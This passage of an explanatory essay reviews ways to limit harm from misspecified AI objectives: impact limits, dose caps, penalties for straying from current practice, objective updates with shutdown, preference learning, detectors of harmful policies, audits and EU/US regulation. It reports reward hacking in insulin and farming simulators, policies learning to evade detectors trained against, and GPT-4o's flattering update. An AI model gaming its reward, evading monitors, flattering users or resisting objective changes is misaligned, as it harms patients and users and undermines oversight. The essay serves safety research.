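A more general approach is to stop the system from changing anything its objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if every unmentioned attribute stays unchanged, and the proxy values the others as people do, any gain on the proxy is also a gain for people. In the grain district with leaking canals, a system that optimises only for grain would, under this rule, repair the canals and leave the aquifer alone. In a district without leaks it could do nothing, even if people would gladly give up some of their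 plentiful groundwater for more grain. They also acknowledge that it is hard to stop a system from affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

### Hard limits

A limit on a system's actions still holds when the objective is badly wrong. When nitrogen was free, Tao and colleagues' maize program applied 19,920 kg per hectare in one season. A limit of 200 kg would have cut that by 99%, even if nobody had noticed the fault in the reward.

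Baja and colleagues built in this ceiling because Dutch rules restrict how much nitrogen farmers may apply. Their reward subtracted 2 kg of wheat for each kilogram of nitrogen applied and nothing for pollution. Every version of the program learned to apply the full 200 kg allowed, so only the ceiling limited how much it used.

The same 200 kg gave very different harvests:

| How the program or farmer chose the doses | Median wheat yield (tonnes per hectare) |
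|---|---|
| Free measurements | 7.86 |
| Realistically priced measurements | 7.46 |
| Three equal doses on fixed dates | 7.30 |
| Very expensive measurements, so almost none taken | 6.63 |
| Doses spread at random over the season | 0.65 |

Nitrogen that the crop doesn't take up can end up in the water, so fields that stay within the same fertiliser cap could pollute by very different amounts. The cap is only a proxy for a limit on leaching, but its big advantage is that an inspector can check it from receipts.

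A limit also has to be low enough to reduce use. Enforcing existing water rights in Kansas would save very little, because holders on average pump less than half of what they are allowed. Tighter limits can reduce pumping. In 2013, farmers in and around Sheridan County, Kansas, came under a local cap of 55 inches of irrigation over five years, meant to cut pumping by about a fifth. Krystal Drysdale and Nathan Hendricks estimated in 2018 that it reduced water use by 26%, mostly because farmers put less water on the same crops. Farmers under such a cap who save water with better equipment or software still can't pump more in total than it allows.

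Laidlaw and colleagues object that a designer who couldn't write the right reward must now write the right limits, which may be just as hard. In the insulin simulator, for example, the obvious safety limit is a maximum dose, which prevents a fatal overdose. But the policy that saved money and harmed the patient presumably gave too little insulin, so a maximum dose would not have stopped it. The objection is weaker for harms that people already understand well, such as those from applying 20 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare.

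### Staying close to current practice

A designer who can't list every harm can still record what doctors or farmers do now. Current practice avoids many dangers that nobody has written down, so a policy that resembles it will probably avoid them too. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem and a training method.

They describe a policy $\pi$ by its *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is how often the policy is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$, with later steps counting for less. The distance between a new policy and the base policy is then

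$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

This is zero if the two policies behave identically. It grows quickly if the new policy often does something that is rare in current practice. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy $\tilde{R}$ and the true reward $R$ under the base policy. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma_R$, and let $\tilde{G}$ be its gain on the proxy, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$. Writing $\chi^2$ for the distance above, the theorem is

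$$G \ge \frac{\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The true gain is at least the proxy gain minus a penalty for departing from current practice, all divided by $r$. The penalty is smaller when the proxy is better. The theorem covers only policies that limit themselves to actions the base policy sometimes takes.

Suppose again that past harvests in the grain district were 15, 20 or 25 units, equally often, so that the correlation between grain and true value was about 0.995. A policy that always harvests 25 does so three times as often as before, which makes $\chi^2$ equal to 2. The theorem then guarantees that the average true value will rise by at least 0.17, and it actually rises by 0.18. For a harvest that has never happened, the distance is infinite and there is no guarantee, so a system trained with this penalty would not try a harvest of 90 or the ideal harvest of 50.

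Chatbot developers already penalise a model for drifting from the original, but their penalty compares the probabilities of single actions. For a chatbot that gives one reply, this is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. An insulin pump, however, makes 288 decisions a day. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looks almost the same one step at a time, but the small reductions add up and move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing the glucose levels that patients reach under each policy reveals the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based on single actions can guarantee a minimum true reward.

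The simulator results match the theory. The table shows the true reward after training on the faulty proxy with different penalties. Each score uses the better of two distance formulas, and scores nearer zero are better.

| Policy | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Penalty on single actions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Penalty on states reached | −54.7 | −10.24 |
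| Penalty on states and actions together | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, the same insulin proxy had produced a score of −599.0. With the best penalty, the program achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic task, the four penalties that took account of the states the program reached gave scores from −10.2 to −11.7, and the best of them achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. The ideal pandemic policy is probably very different from any of the government strategies that were mixed to form the base.

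These scores also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the best result. A hospital could not do this without knowing the true reward. The theorem suggests a strength of $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and a hospital could estimate $r$ by having doctors review a sample of past cases. That is much easier than writing down the true reward, though a small sample might contain few of the cases where the proxy fails.

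A policy tied to current practice is safer, but it keeps that practice's faults. The profit-only maize program polluted less because it departed a long way from the Florida growers' guide, and a strong penalty for departing from the guide would have prevented much of that improvement. Similarly, a care-management program held close to past spending would continue to underspend on Black patients. Staying near the base policy makes most sense where existing treatment is good and a mistake can kill, as with insulin dosing, and little sense where current practice is the problem, as with an aquifer that every farm is already draining.

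### Changing the objective during use

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about unlimited loss assumes that people set a proxy objective once and never change it. The paper also considers a case where a person inspects the world at regular intervals and can then replace the proxy or switch the machine off.

Inspection alone cannot rule out a loss, because a machine might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain on its proxy before the first review. The only way to rule out a loss is to switch the machine off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up attributes missing from its proxy only as far as raising the proxy requires. Under this assumption, they prove that a suitable proxy brings a true improvement as long as the world stays close to its current state. The proxy should contain the attributes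 with the highest sensitivity, which is the value of a little more of an attribute divided by the resources it requires, and the right attributes to include change as the world changes.

In the grain district, which starts with 20 units of grain and 80 of water, grain is the right proxy at first. A system that moves 10 units a year reaches an even split after three annual reviews, and the person should then stop it. A system that moves 70 units a year reaches 90 units of grain and 10 of water before the first review, leaving the district worse off than at the start. The guarantee depends on the system changing the world slowly relative to how fast people react.

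The strongest result comes from combining updates to the proxy with the rule against changing anything the proxy doesn't mention. At each review, the person chooses a proxy containing the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and everything else stays fixed. Repeating this eventually leads to the best possible state. The machine must never interfere with attempts to change its objective, and the person must know what every attribute is worth at the margin, which isn't possible in a district that doesn't measure its groundwater.

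Institutions differ widely in how fast they react. Four days after OpenAI started releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it began withdrawing it. In 2015, a patient group warned about the five-year cap on survival in the UK's liver transplant score, and in December 2025 there was still no date for a new score. Users could see the flattery for themselves, but no one can tell from a single death or complaint that a score undervalues the decades a young patient might have gained.

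### Learning the objective from people's choices

People who can see that a reward is wrong may still be unable to write a better one. They often find it easier to look at two outcomes and say which they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such choices to repair a proxy by learning a correction, $g$, to add to it:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = \hat{r}_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows the action. The method first trains a policy on the current reward. It then pairs runs of that policy with runs of a reference policy, such as existing practice, and asks which run in each pair is better. From the answers it adjusts $g$, and then the cycle starts again. Where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the method tries to leave it alone. Where the ranking is wrong, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse run, because most known cases of reward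 hacking come from a proxy that overrates something.

In both health simulators, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy, and the method needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy acted at random. This is an advantage over penalising departures from current practice, which works only if current practice is decent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the comparisons contain no errors.

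A computer supplied all the preferences between runs. People would find these comparisons difficult because each insulin run simulates 20 days, with a decision every five minutes, and each pandemic run simulates about six months. The insulin repair was also incomplete. When the researchers trained on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair, the results eventually got worse, which suggests that the reward still had faults the comparisons had missed.

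That method has to run a harmful policy before anyone can object to it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on patients. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about imagined outcomes. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The paper's method then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features. One question might be whether a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases is better than looser rules with more critical cases. The method calculates a weight for each feature from the answers.

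The obvious alternative is to describe the goal to a language model and ask it to write the reward. To compare the two approaches, the researchers ranked 500 simulated runs by the true reward and by each new one, and scored the agreement from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order). In one insulin test, the true reward was to minimise the patient's health risk. Given a realistic description of this goal, the language model wrote rewards that scored 0.27 on average, and a much more detailed description brought no improvement (0.21). The new method, with a language model answering the comparisons, scored 0.85 and 0.84 with the same descriptions. The new method did worse on a pandemic goal that balanced infections against restrictions, scoring only 0.32 with the detailed description. Each score is an average of three attempts, which in some cases varied widely. Even so, these results should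 worry a hospital that plans to state its goal in plain English and let a model write the formula.

High agreement is not yet evidence of safety, because the 500 runs came from policies trained on the true reward, and the researchers did not train any on the new rewards. In the grain district, grain and true value agreed almost perfectly over ordinary harvests but diverged completely at large ones. The researchers also haven't yet tested the method with people, who may struggle to judge impossible outcomes.

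The choice of whom to ask matters at least as much as the method of asking, because even a perfect version of the method would learn only what that person wants. One of the pandemic goals in the test was to keep restrictions strict and steady even when few people were infected, and the method reproduced it fairly well (0.71 to 0.74). If a farm's owner answers the questions, the resulting reward will probably neglect the neighbours' wells as much as a hand-written one would.

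### Detecting a harmful policy

Another approach leaves the objective alone and tries to catch bad policies before anyone uses them. Pan and colleagues used simple detectors that compare new policies with one trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable. At each step, a detector measures how much the new policy's action differs from the one the trusted policy would take in the same situation. It then combines these differences into one suspicion score, using either their average or their range.

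The table gives the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. In the traffic task, the proxy measured speed only near a junction.

| Detector | Pandemic | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, first formula | 45.2% | 74.6% |
| Average difference, second formula | 59.5% | 74.6% |
| Range of differences, second formula | 88.1% | 57.1% |

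The best detector for the pandemic was the worst for traffic, so somebody who didn't already know what kind of failure to expect would have had no good way to choose a detector. The range may work better in the pandemic because the harmful policies differ sharply from the trusted one on a few early days, which an average over the whole run would hide. The pandemic sample was also tiny. Its six harmful and seven acceptable policies make 42 pairs, of which the best detector ranked 37 correctly.

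All three detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, so they can also flag an excellent new policy. The profit-only maize program would have looked very suspicious compared with the growers' guide. The detectors also compare single actions, so they could miss an insulin policy that gives slightly too little at every step. Pan and colleagues warn that if developers use a detector's score in training, the policy will learn to avoid detection, whether or not it becomes less harmful. A detector is probably most useful for deciding which policies a person should examine first.

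### Audits, test farms and monitoring

An audit of the label would have caught the fault in the American care-management algorithm. In 2021 Ziad Obermeyer and others published a playbook, based on that case, which advises health organisations to list the algorithms they use, write down what each one should ideally predict and what it actually predicts, and check whether groups with equal scores have equal needs. Writing down the two targets takes almost no effort, and a hospital that listed "medical need" as the ideal and "total cost" as the actual would at least have had to explain the difference.

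The third step requires a measure of need, which can have the same flaw as cost. A count of chronic illnesses depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. Laboratory results are better, but only for patients who have had tests. An audit also works only if the company acts on it, which is less likely where the company earns a share of the savings from refused treatment, as in WISeR.

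For farms, the main proposals are to include ecologists in design teams and to try new systems first on supervised test farms, or "digital sandboxes". An ecologist would mainly help by pointing out what the system's goal leaves out. In 1994, an ecologist might have asked which animals eat dead cattle, a question that programmers and vets could easily overlook. But a company whose customers pay for yield can ignore the ecologist's answer, so the advice needs to be enforced, for example by making it a condition of public funding.

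The Hands Free Hectare project at Harper Adams University in England, which grows crops with autonomous machines on a small plot, is one such test site. Developers can discover on a closed site that a program floods the field or applies tonnes of fertiliser, but they need a larger area to detect a falling water table, resistant weeds or the effects of 1,000 farms following the same advice. Soil decline takes more seasons to detect than most developers will wait. Governments could partly make up for these limits by lending public land for longer trials and releasing systems in progressively larger stages. Developers could also share anonymised records of failed trials so that others don't repeat them.

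Slow or widespread harm will mostly appear after release, and a single hospital or farm is usually too small to notice it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to help treat 500 patients a year, ten of whom would normally die, and the tool causes one extra death per 1,000 patients. That adds one death every two years, too few for the hospital to notice. A registry covering 200 such hospitals would record about 2,100 deaths a year instead of the expected 2,000. The extra 100 deaths are a little over twice the usual chance variation, enough to justify an investigation.

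Monitoring also needs the right comparison. Neighbouring farms share a falling water table, so researchers studying an AI irrigation adviser would have to compare whole districts with and without it. This is much easier if the developer releases the system in some districts before others, because after a nationwide launch there may be no districts without it.

### What EU and US rules examine

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need outside approval, and tools that sort emergency patients by urgency. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* lists employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the other high-risk uses. That list does not include farming, and the requirements would not normally apply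 to an ordinary AI crop adviser.

The EU AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to state what the system is "designed to optimise for". An assessor who read "total healthcare cost" there would have good reason to ask questions, but the Act doesn't require the objective to match what patients need. Developers must also assess foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This requirement would cover an unfair triage score much better than slow damage to soil or wildlife.

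Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amendments to 27 July. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. The European Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already contains similar ones, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. The delay has therefore disappointed people who want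 lighter rules as well as those who want the existing ones enforced.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration assesses whether a medical device is safe and effective for its intended use. This can expose a harmful objective if the harm shows up in the evidence, but a product can pass by accurately doing what its maker says it does. A 2016 law exempts administrative software and some tools whose advice doctors can check for themselves, so the agency may never review an algorithm that ranks patients for a care programme. Since 2024, private Medicare insurers have had to base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances. This restricts how they may use a predicted length of stay, but not how a developer trains the tool that predicts it.

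Neither the EU nor the United States has a law specifically on the objectives of farm software. Ordinary farm law restrains it instead, because limits on fertiliser, pesticides and water bind the farmer even when the plan comes from software. How well this works depends on those limits. An American farmer who sprays against the instructions on a pesticide label breaks federal law even if an app recommended it, but the Clean Water Act's permit system exempts most of the nitrate that runs off the farmer's fields.
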